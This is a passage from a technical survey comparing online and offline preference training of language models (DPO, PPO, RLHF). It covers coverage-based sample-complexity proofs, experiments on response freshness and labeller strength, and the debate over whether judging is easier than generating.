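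Each round of on-policy DPO samples $n$ pairs from the current policy, gets them labelled, and fits a new policy to that batch alone. If the current policy is at distance $r$ from the target, the new distance satisfies, leaving out constants and several other factors,

$$r_{\text{new}}^2 \approx \frac{C(r)}{n}$$

A smaller distance improves the coverage of the next batch, which reduces the distance further. For example, let $C(r) = e^{2r}$, start with a coverage constant of 1,000, and label 1,000 pairs in each round:

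| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 1.2 | 0.034 |

If all 3,000 pairs came from the initial policy, the same formula would give a distance of 0.58.

Kim and colleagues prove that offline learning can't avoid this penalty in the worst case. Any learner whose comparisons all come from the initial policy can need at least about $C/\delta^2$ of them, where $C$ is the initial coverage constant. On-policy DPO needs about $C \ln(1/\delta)$. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the offline learner can need about 400,000 comparisons and on-policy DPO about 3,000. The offline bound also applies to PPO with a reward model fitted once, so the advantage of fresh comparisons here differs from the one Song and colleagues proved for RLHF.

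The figure of 3,000 is somewhat too low for online training, because the last batch must be large enough for the required precision, however good its coverage. In the example, a fourth round of 1,000 would only reduce the distance from 0.034 to 0.033. The full bound is the larger of $C \ln(R/\delta)$ and $R^2/\delta^2$, where $R$ is the greatest distance that the theory allows between the initial policy and the target. If the coverage constant $C$ is 1,000, $R$ must be at least about 3.5, which raises the total to about 5,000. In one of the paper's worst cases for offline learning, $C$ is about $e^R$, so $R$ is about 7 and the total is close to 20,000, still far fewer comparisons than 400,000.

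These numbers show how the number of labels needed grows, not how many a real run would take. The constants in the proof run into the thousands even before accounting for the number of features. The offline bound applies to an unfavourable initial policy, and a dataset from another model could have much better coverage.

The first batch also has to be large enough. In the example, 50 pairs would guarantee only a distance of 4.5, which is worse than the starting point. The theorem requires the size of each batch to be at least proportional to $C$. Offline learning has the same minimum, so fresh labels remove the extra factor of $1/\delta^2$ but not the dependence on $C$. If the starting model almost never writes good responses, $C$ is enormous and both methods fail, as in Xie and colleagues' example.

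Two further assumptions limit how directly the proof applies to language models. One is that the features stay fixed, whereas a language model's internal features change as it trains. The other is that the labeller follows the true preferences exactly. If an AI judge favours long answers, for example, more rounds will bring the policy closer to the judge's preferences rather than people's.

Fresh comparisons also gave better results in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with labels from a reward model, and on-policy DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after its first, second and third rounds. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes through fixed data. On a summarization task, offline DPO stopped improving after about one pass, while on-policy DPO improved over five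 rounds. But the on-policy run used newly labelled pairs for every prompt in each round, while the offline run reused the first batch, so the on-policy run had about five times as many labels.

The theory also implies that, if coverage improves quickly enough, labels are best collected in large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, with smaller batches in between. The number of rounds then no longer depends on the precision required.

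### Two rounds with well-chosen comparisons

A developer could also reduce the number of rounds by choosing better responses to compare. Kim and colleagues design a fixed distribution of prompts and responses that keeps the uncertainty low for every possible prompt and response. They calculate it using G-optimal design, a method from statistics, which requires the features but no labels. Half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy.

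In the first round, the designed half makes the estimate accurate enough that the resulting policy has good coverage. In the second, samples from that policy make the estimate accurate for the responses the best policy would give. Two rounds are enough, and each needs about $dR^2/\delta^2$ comparisons, with $\delta$ now weighted by how much each feature varies under the best policy. The coverage constant $C$ no longer appears. Xiong and colleagues' method needs about $d$ rounds and must recompute its enhancer after each one.

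Developers could therefore prepare half the data before training, and some of the benefit of online training comes from having informative comparisons, whoever wrote the responses. However, the design requires a separate calculation over all possible responses for every prompt, which is feasible for a small set of responses but not for free-form text. Kim and colleagues leave open whether developers can avoid repeating this calculation for every prompt.

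### Combining old and new comparisons

Developers often already have a large preference dataset. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds such data to XPO. At each step, the algorithm trains on all the new comparisons and a sample of the old ones, and it keeps XPO's exploration term.

When rewards are linear in $d$ features, a learner that uses only old comparisons or only new ones has a worst-case shortfall of at least about $\sqrt{d^2/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. The hybrid method's shortfall after $T$ new comparisons is about $\sqrt{d \cdot d_{\text{hyb}}/T}$, where $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of feature directions that the old data covers poorly. If the old data covers 75 of 100 directions well, the hybrid method would need about a quarter as many new comparisons as the lower bound requires for purely online learning. This estimate omits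 the factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$ that the hybrid method inherits from XPO.

The old data can help even if it contains none of the responses that the best policy would give, because comparisons of poor responses can still show how much people care about a feature. Bose and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated problem with 500 possible responses. Starting with 500 old comparisons, the method came closer to the best policy than purely offline or purely online methods did with the same total number of comparisons.

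## Experiments that compare offline and online training

The proofs show that offline training does worse than online training under some conditions, but they don't show how much worse it does with ordinary models and data. Researchers ran most of the direct comparisons in 2024, on models that are small by today's standards, and nearly all of the results favoured online training. Many of these experiments changed the labels, the prompts or the training method as well as the source of the responses, so they don't all measure the same thing.

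### The same loss and the same preference data

Tang and colleagues published the most tightly controlled comparison in May 2024. They kept the loss and the preference data the same for both methods and changed only where the responses came from. They used IPO, which is similar to DPO but has a squared loss. The data came from four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots.

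The team needed a way to compare any two responses, so they trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels and treated its outputs as ground truth. They used it to relabel all the pairs before training and to score the finished policies afterwards.

In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, the team first fitted a second, smaller preference model to the same pairs. The policy then sampled two responses to each prompt, and the smaller model chose between them. Both methods therefore relied on the same information about preferences.

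The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that drifts further has more opportunity both to improve and to exploit errors in its training signal. With both methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given KL divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the lead, since the researchers tried many settings for them and only one for the online runs.

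Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence and deliberately left compute out of the comparison, although online training needs extra compute for a preference model and constant sampling. They also tested the policies on prompts from the training set, so the results don't show how either method handles new prompts.

### Five possible explanations

The team then tested five explanations for the gap. The first was coverage, the idea that online training does better because it trains on a wider range of responses. To test this, they saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Offline training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the policy also starts from the same point. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than with ordinary offline training, even though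 it saw the same prompts, responses and labels as in the online run.

Chatbot Arena was an exception, where training on the shuffled record brought the policy close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did not lower performance on any reported task, but performance dropped as the order became more random. The responses apparently need to be recent but not perfectly up to date.

They next tested whether the original responses were too poor to learn from. They sampled new pairs from a policy at the end of online training, which had a very high win rate, and had the large judge label them. Offline training on these better responses barely improved on the starting model. In theory, training should have produced a policy that beats the source of the data, but this assumes that the source has some chance of giving every possible response. In practice, a strong policy gives only a narrow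 range of responses. Its pairs show which of two good responses is better, but may provide little information about the mediocre responses that the starting model usually gives.

In further tests of offline training, the responses' similarity to the starting model's own output mattered more than their quality or the contrast between them. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Pairing responses from an early online policy with responses from a late one increased the difference in quality within each pair, but this didn't help.

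The third explanation concerned how accurately policies tell good responses from bad. A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also act as a classifier by picking whichever response has gained more probability relative to the reference policy. Separate preference models were better at this, with training accuracy of about 70% to 90%, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among the offline policies, higher accuracy did not go with a higher win rate. The online policies wrote better responses even though their accuracy on the original pairs stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

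Tang and colleagues attribute the online policy's weaker classification to its changing training data. As soon as the policy improves on one batch, it starts to produce different responses, so it never learns to classify any fixed set. Offline training produces a better classifier, but often by making both responses in a pair less likely. Any improvement in what the policy writes then comes indirectly, from other responses becoming more likely.

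The team also tested a loss that only raises the probability of preferred responses, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. This should have closed the gap if indirectness were the only cause, but online training still did better on summarization and helpfulness. On Chatbot Arena, the offline version was as good or slightly better. With this loss, training on the shuffled record worked about as well as online training. Coverage therefore explains the gap much better for a loss that only imitates good responses than for one that also lowers the probability of bad ones.

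Finally, they trained larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, training on the shuffled record came much closer to online training as the policy grew. The gap between online and ordinary offline training also narrowed, but more slowly. These larger runs used smaller batches and fewer steps to save computing time. The trend still matters for current models, which are far larger than 11 billion parameters, because the evidence against the coverage explanation is strongest for the smallest policies in the study.

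### Two meanings of coverage

The apparent conflict between these results and the coverage proofs comes from two different meanings of "coverage". Song and colleagues' coverage constant is a ratio of probabilities, while Tang and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the collection of responses that a run trains on.

The shuffled record should have good coverage of the final online policy in Song and colleagues' sense too. About 4,000 successive policies each contributed an equal share of the pairs, so the ratio of a response's probability under the final policy to its probability in the record can't exceed about 4,000. If the last 1,000 policies were nearly identical, the limit would be only about 4.

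But Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO requires global coverage, which no training run can provide, so it didn't imply that offline training on the shuffled record would succeed. The experiment is evidence against the simpler idea that online training works better because it uses a greater variety of responses.

The effect of shuffling also points to a factor that the proofs leave out, the path that a network takes during training. The proofs concern how much a set of pairs reveals about people's preferences, which doesn't depend on the order of the pairs, so order can matter only through that path. As the three-response example showed, bad policies can fit the recorded pairs as well as good ones do, and the order of training may determine which policy a run reaches. If an online policy starts to favour a bad new response, it will soon sample that response and get a label for it. A policy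 that trains on the shuffled record follows a different path, and the record may contain nothing that corrects its mistakes.

### How often to refresh the responses

If slightly old responses are good enough, a developer doesn't need to sample from the latest model at every step. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (June 2025, revised September 2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and used a separate copy of the model to generate responses. They updated this copy after every step in online training, every 5, 10 or 100 steps in what they call semi-online training, and never in offline training.

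The researchers trained one set of models on maths problems, where a program checked the final answers, and another on chat prompts from real users, where a reward model scored the responses. They paired a randomly chosen correct response with an incorrect one for each maths problem, and the highest-scoring response with the lowest for each chat prompt. The table shows accuracy on three maths tests and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by a version of GPT-4.

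| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% | 83.1% |
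| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% | 75.2% |

On maths, refreshing the responses every 100 steps gave the full benefit of online training. The differences between the online and semi-online results are within the margin of error, which is about 1.2 to 1.6 points on Math500 and about 5 on AMC23. On chat, refreshing every 10 steps gave 95% of online DPO's advantage over offline DPO, but refreshing every 100 steps made training too unstable to use. There were only 1,000 chat prompts, and one pass through them took about 32 steps, so in 100 steps the model went through the prompts about three times with responses generated by the same old copy of the model.

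The offline runs also learned from the model's own responses, sampled before training, so an initial mismatch between the responses and the model can't explain these gaps. The responses became outdated as the model changed during training, as Guo and colleagues had argued they would.

The maths comparison has a flaw, because the refresh rate was not the only difference between the runs. The online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference model along with the copy that generated responses, while offline DPO kept the original reference model throughout. The drift penalty therefore held the offline policy closer to its starting point. The researchers updated the reference model because online DPO on maths sometimes collapsed into very short responses when it was fixed. GRPO did well with a fixed reference model, but it also used a much weaker penalty.

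The chat comparison doesn't have this problem, since every run kept the original reference model. Its weakness is that the reward model favoured long responses, and responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval's win rate also corrects for length. When GPT-4o was the judge, the gap was smaller but still large, with win rates of 39.4% for offline DPO and 62.8% for online DPO.

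Online training on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from the untrained model's 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math prompts together avoided this loss, scoring 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge. Fresh responses improved the policy on whatever the reward measured, but could weaken its other abilities.

The size of the advantage varies greatly between experiments. In Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiment with the closely related Llama 3 8B Instruct, the lead on AlpacaEval was only about four points. That experiment had far fewer refreshes and a different reward model, so the two results can't be compared directly. The same method did better in both, but a developer could not use either result to predict the gain for a new model.

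Infrequent refreshing appeals to developers mainly because it is efficient. When the generating copy stays fixed for 100 steps, many machines can produce the responses for all those steps in parallel, without waiting for each update. This matters most for large models, which are slow to generate text.

### When fresh responses matter

Online training may help little if the starting model already gives good responses most of the time. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested this by separating two conditions that other experiments mix. One is whether the best responses are common under the reference policy, which is close to the coverage that the proofs describe. The other is whether the preference pairs resemble the reference policy's own output.

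One study used artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on response length. In one task, shorter was always better, so the reference policy rarely produced the best responses. In another, the best length was the average length in the data. The study trained policies with PPO and varied the number of responses sampled before each set of updates from 64 to 256. Each update used 64 responses, so with a sample of 256, the last update in the set used responses from a policy that was three updates old.

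Fresher samples led to faster improvement when short responses were best, but made almost no difference when responses of average length were best. In a third task, 95% of the responses in the preference data had been shortened, so the data no longer resembled the reference policy's output. Short responses were again best, and fresh samples had a larger advantage than in the first task, at least as measured by the reward model. Fresher samples also gave higher rewards with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with realistic prompts and simulated human preferences.

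Three updates mattered here while 100 did not in the Meta experiment, but the two experiments measured different things. Tajwar and colleagues mostly measured how quickly the reward rose, while Lanchantin and colleagues compared the models they selected after training. Some old data was harmless in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments too. PPO learned about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, which they attribute to its clipping rule.

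The length tasks are not subject to the failure that Xie and colleagues proved for policies that almost never give a good response. A slightly shorter response earns a slightly higher reward, so the policy can improve in small steps.

Tajwar and colleagues also studied where probability goes when DPO takes it away from rejected responses. With the small Pythia model, preferred and rejected responses both became less likely, much as Tang and colleagues later found. With the larger Mistral 7B, trained on pairs from models of different ability, preferred responses became more likely. The researchers think the larger model and the clearer differences between paired responses made this possible. When neither condition holds, the probability goes to responses outside the data, and those responses may be good or bad.

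Sampling from the current policy shows where that probability has gone, so it should work especially well with a loss like DPO's. In the two tasks where short responses were best, on-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO and reached better results. It also did better than PPO. When responses of average length were best, all the methods did about equally well.

### Fresh responses or better labels

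A comparison can favour online training because the online run has a better labeller. Guo and colleagues reported some of the largest gaps between online and offline training in 2024, and the difference in labellers explains much of those gaps. Their offline DPO runs learned from human preferences in existing datasets. Their online runs started from the same small model, PaLM 2-XS, but learned from the judgements of the much larger PaLM 2-L.

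Human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO on all three tasks. Online DPO won 64% of comparisons and lost 8% for summaries, won 59% and lost 20% for helpfulness, and won 60% and lost 4% for harmlessness. The rest were ties. The online policies tended to write longer responses, which people often prefer, but raters also scored their summaries higher than offline summaries of the same length. Offline DPO also overfitted. Its win rate on summaries dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. Overfitting doesn't explain the human ratings, because the researchers selected the best version of each model for those.

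A repeat of the summarization experiment used labellers of different sizes and another model, Gemini Pro, as the judge. With PaLM 2-L as the labeller, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons. With the medium-sized PaLM 2-S it won 47%, and with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy, it won only 36%. Human raters scored the two methods almost equally in that last case, giving online DPO 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46.

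Fresh responses may still have helped. A small model's labels are probably worse than people's, yet online DPO almost made up for that in the human ratings. On the helpfulness task, a PaLM 2-S policy trained online with labels from the weaker PaLM 2-XS still won 59% of comparisons against offline DPO. It won 89% when PaLM 2-L provided the labels. Together, these results make a good case for sampling fresh responses and having a strong model judge them, but they can't show how much each contributes.

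*LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that one online pair is about as useful as ten offline pairs, but the labels for the two kinds of pairs also came from different sources. The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2b offline on pairs from a mixture of public datasets. For online training, they sampled five responses to each prompt from the model, used a small ranking model called Pair-RM to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs.

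| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Chat score | Knowledge and reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| 10,000 offline pairs | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| 100,000 offline pairs | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 1,000 online | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 5,000 online | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 10,000 online | 14.6 | 55.32 |

The chat score is a win rate against GPT-3.5 on 500 difficult prompts, and the other score is an average over tests of knowledge, maths and reasoning. Training on 10,000 online pairs raised the model's chat score almost to that of the model trained on 100,000 offline pairs, but did not improve its knowledge and reasoning score. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model is unlikely to learn new facts or skills from its own responses, whereas the offline pairs included responses from other models.

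The ratio of ten to one is only a rough guide. The online model had already trained on 10,000 offline pairs, so it used 20,000 pairs in total. Its prompts all came from one chat dataset, UltraFeedback, while about two thirds of the offline mixture came from two older datasets of dialogue and summaries. With 500 prompts, a score near 15% has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, and the range from 12.7 to 14.9 is only slightly larger than that. The experiment tested a modest form of online training, since the researchers sampled the responses in a single round instead of sampling new ones as the policy changed.

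Yu and colleagues later applied the full recipe to Llama 3 8B, and a round of online DPO after offline DPO again helped mainly with chat. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 21.8% to 26.8%, while the average on the knowledge and reasoning tests barely rose, from 71.28 to 71.41. This result supports adding an online round at the end of training, but it doesn't show that a developer could skip the offline stage.

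### PPO against DPO

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO as complete methods in April 2024. They wanted to explain why DPO led many academic benchmarks while the best-known commercial chatbots relied on PPO. PPO did better than DPO in all their tests, which ranged from dialogue to competitive programming.

Part of their answer was that earlier researchers had not been getting the best performance from PPO. Three changes made the most difference: using large batches, rescaling the estimates of how much better than expected each response was, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. The last change loosens the drift penalty, much as the moving reference model did in the Meta maths experiment. The comparison therefore shows how well a carefully tuned PPO can perform, but its advantage can't be attributed to online sampling alone, because the two methods differ in other ways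 too.

Their best-known result provides even less evidence about DPO. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of problems when it could submit ten programs chosen from 1,000 attempts. The previous figure of 16.4% came from AlphaCode, an older 41-billion-parameter system that was not trained with DPO.

Xu and colleagues' experiments on DPO are more relevant to sampling. They used a safety dataset in which the preferred response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the model's own outputs and the responses in the preference data. Meta's later results are consistent with this, since online DPO did at least as well as GRPO on most of the tests and both did much better than offline DPO. In these experiments, the choice between DPO and a reinforcement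 learning algorithm mattered less than whether the responses came from a recent version of the policy.

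## The view that judging answers is easier than writing them

Sampling from a recent policy improved results even when the labels came from a reward model fitted to the old preference pairs. In March 2025, Swamy and colleagues argued that this is puzzling. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, no calculation on a dataset can add information about whatever produced it. The reward model is calculated from the preference pairs, and the policy's new responses contain no human judgements, so together they can't reveal anything about people's preferences that was missing from the pairs. Fitting a reward model may even lose information, so DPO, which learns from the pairs directly, should do at least as well.

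### When both methods reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues' proof that online and offline training share the same best solutions is simplest without a reference policy, where a bonus for varied responses replaces the KL penalty. The offline method treats $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ as the reward of a response and fits it to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. The online method fits a separate reward $\hat r$ to the same pairs, and its best policy is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. If the reward model can represent exactly the functions that the policy can, both fits choose the same function, and reinforcement learning only undoes the logarithm:

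$$\pi_{\text{online}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\hat r(x,y)} = e^{\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

For example, suppose there are two possible responses and people prefer the first 75% of the time. The offline policy gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. The reward model learns rewards of $\log 0.75$ and $\log 0.25$, and reinforcement learning turns these back into probabilities of 75% and 25%.

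The proof assumes that every stage of training finds the exact optimum. When training uses a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the policy network can represent the best solution. If several policies fit the pairs equally well, as in the three-response example, the methods have the same set of solutions but may reach different ones.

### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues reject

To find out which assumption fails in practice, the researchers trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. Policies and reward models started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same pairs. For online DPO, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO with unchanged settings. They sampled all the responses before training, so this was a single round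 of iterative training. It still beat offline DPO, with a win rate 10 to 12 points higher in one set of runs. A further round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Weak control of drift can't explain this gap, because both methods used the same penalty. Tang and colleagues concluded that fresh responses are valuable in themselves, but Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has identified a mechanism. In principle, one could calculate the best policy from the reward model without sampling. But this objection is about whether sampling adds information, and it leaves open whether sampling helps by changing the path training takes.

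Redundant data can also make a problem easier to solve, just as extra filled squares make a Sudoku easier even when the puzzle already has only one solution. If online samples helped in this way, more of them should help further. The researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, but the win rate hardly changed.

Another possible explanation was that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset from the starting model's own responses and had GPT-4o label them. A round of online DPO still improved the policy that had finished offline DPO, which counts against this explanation. But online DPO from the starting model now only matched offline DPO, so the reward model gave an advantage only with responses from an improved policy. That fits an explanation based on fresh responses at least as well, although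 the change of labeller makes the comparison less clear.

The last explanation they considered was that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. They found that reward models were already better at judging held-out pairs similar to the training data, and that the models that scored best on those pairs also picked the best summaries from large sets of new samples. These findings support the explanation but don't show why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ.

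### Simple judges and complicated writers

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the gap between generation and verification, the idea that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, judging a route through a maze only requires knowing that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas walking through the maze requires knowing the right direction at every square.

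If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn it from few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple rule. DPO searches among all the policies the network can represent, so Swamy and colleagues expect it to need more data. They prove that reinforcement learning finds the policy in the smaller group that best fits the comparisons, provided it reaches the exact optimum and the resulting policy's implicit reward is also one of the simple rules. DPO would do equally well if it searched only that group, but they know of no practical way to do this without first fitting a reward model.

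This explanation has to hold even when both networks can represent the same functions. Swamy and colleagues point to evidence that large networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even if they could represent complicated ones. The simple rule about whole responses becomes complicated when a policy has to express it one token at a time. Shi and colleagues give a formula for this. For a response of two tokens, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of the first token by $e^{q/\beta}$, where

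$$q(y_1) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y_2 \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_1)}\Big[e^{r(x, y_1, y_2)/\beta}\Big]$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reward is 2 if the second word is right and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gets the second word right 90% of the time after starting with A, and 10% of the time after starting with B. A reward model only has to check the second word. The best policy must also raise the odds of A over B to about four times what they are under the reference policy, because $q$ is 1.91 for A and 0.49 for B. A policy trained to match it therefore has to learn how the reference policy tends to continue after each first word, as well as what people prefer.

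### Making judging as hard as writing

Summarization does seem to be a task with a simple rule. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of several samples, models much smaller than the policy did almost as well as models of the same size, and larger ones did no better.

They then tried to remove the gap between judging and writing in two ways. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. With so little to plan, writing a summary should be about as easy as judging one. In a test on 6,000 prompts, a round of online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate by only about one percentage point.

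Coverage could also explain this result, because the original data can cover short responses far more easily than long ones. But GPT-4o wrote the two-word summaries in the training pairs, and that mismatch should have given fresh sampling an advantage.

In the other experiment, the summaries were normal length, but the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a summary written by a person. To judge perfectly, a reward model would have to encode the human summary for every post, and a model that encoded it could output it as its answer. Online DPO gave no improvement over offline DPO. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

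This is better evidence that coverage isn't the whole explanation, because the responses were as long as before. But a reward model that isn't given the human summary can only estimate the overlap, so any theory in which online training depends on an accurate reward model would predict a similar failure.

Shi and colleagues tested other parts of the argument with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They trained separate reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, and the reward models were more accurate than the DPO policies when data was scarce. In another experiment, they froze half of the policy's layers to limit the range of policies it could represent. RLHF with a perfect reward model then outperformed online DPO, even though both used fresh samples. When they instead limited the reward model and trained the whole policy, online DPO did better.

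### Why DPO's implicit reward is less accurate

Swamy and colleagues also support their explanation by citing reward models' better accuracy on held-out pairs, since a policy has to learn the harder task of writing. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that a policy's implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ even if the policy becomes at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely to write a right answer. If $\delta = \beta$ and the reference policy writes a right answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy may judge perfectly and still write one less than three times in a billion.

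Researchers tested this view on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. A Pythia model with a billion parameters, trained with the DPO loss, never wrote a valid route, though it picked the valid one in 99.3% of new pairs, against 98.0% for a separate reward model.

Razin and colleagues attribute the usual difference in accuracy to wording. Token probabilities must add up to one, so making one word more likely can make a synonym less likely. In one test, both kinds of model learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. When the researchers reworded the answers, the separate reward models were right every time and the implicit rewards about 2% of the time. After training on UltraFeedback, separate reward models averaged 75.2% accuracy on held-out pairs, and implicit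 rewards averaged 64.6%. On maths and code, implicit rewards were more accurate, at 72.0% compared with 62.1% for separate reward models.

These results weaken one piece of evidence for the judging explanation but don't refute the explanation itself. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing answers may still contribute to the difference between policies trained with DPO and those trained with RLHF.

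### New labels add information

The puzzle arises only when all the labels come from a reward model fitted to the original pairs. When people label new responses, as in Kim and colleagues' proof, the data processing inequality no longer implies that offline training should do as well. A stronger AI judge, or a reward model trained on additional comparisons, also adds outside information. Verifiable rewards do too, because testing a new program shows whether it works.

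In many real systems, the extra information that online training uses is therefore enough to explain why it outperforms offline training. Easy judging still matters in these systems because it reduces the effort needed to obtain labels.

### Recovering part of the advantage without sampling

If much of the advantage comes from the reward model, offline training should improve when it can use one. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026). Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Their method, DP3O, fits a separate preference model to the original pairs, then uses that model's estimated probabilities as labels for the same pairs.

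Let $\hat p$ be the preference model's estimate that the recorded winner is better, and $p_\theta$ the estimate implied by the policy. DP3O minimizes

$$-t \log p_\theta - (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta), \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is DPO, which always pushes $p_\theta$ towards 100%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\hat p = 70\%$, the target is 85%, so training no longer treats a narrow win as certain.

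The main experiment used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A larger reward model provided the "true" preferences for labelling and evaluation. The preference model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and was trained only on the original pairs. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, with eight responses per prompt. The win rates below average comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses.

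| Method | Average win rate | Gain in true reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, labels from the policy's implicit reward | 66.8% | – | – |
| Iterative DPO, labels from the preference model | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |
| Iterative DP3O | 74.3% | – | – |

DP3O closed only about half of the gap to iterative DPO in win rate and a third of the gap in reward, although Zhang and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable. Two methods that soften every label by a fixed amount did worse than DPO, so the benefit came from the preference model's estimates rather than from softer labels in general.

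The iterative runs show that sampling also matters. With labels from the policy's own implicit reward, iterative DPO gained about 3.5 points over offline DPO. Using labels from the preference model instead added another six. Adding new samples to DP3O raised its win rate by about six points, even though it already used the preference model's estimates.

The preference model can also make the policy worse. When the researchers randomly flipped 45% of the original labels, iterative DPO's average win rate fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO reached 37.6% and DP3O 39.9%. The policy got worse with each round of iterative training because it was trained on the preference model's mistaken labels.

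DP3O's gains over DPO were modest on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DP3O's length-controlled win rate was 17.6% with Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 18.2% for DPO. The DPO figures came from an earlier paper.

### Telling the judging and coverage explanations apart

If coverage is the main cause, the gap between offline and online training should shrink when the original data includes a wider range of good responses. If the main cause is that judging is easier than writing, broader data should matter less, and the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to teach the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues varied the size of their dataset and found a roughly constant gap, which they attribute to having far too few comparisons even in the full set. They also expect a larger gap in long conversations and agent tasks, where a policy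 has to plan further ahead.

Neither explanation fits all the existing results. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, small policies learned little from a fixed dataset that contained both the online responses and the reward model's labels for them, so a good judge was evidently not enough in that case.

A more decisive experiment would vary only how complicated the reward is, keeping the prompts, the responses and the reward model's accuracy the same. If coverage explains the gap between online and offline training, the gap should stay the same. If the judging explanation is right, the gap should shrink as the reward becomes more complicated. Researchers could also broaden the responses in the original data while keeping the reward and the number of comparisons fixed. This should narrow the gap if coverage explains it, but change it little if the judging explanation is right.

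## Published training methods from 2022 to 2024

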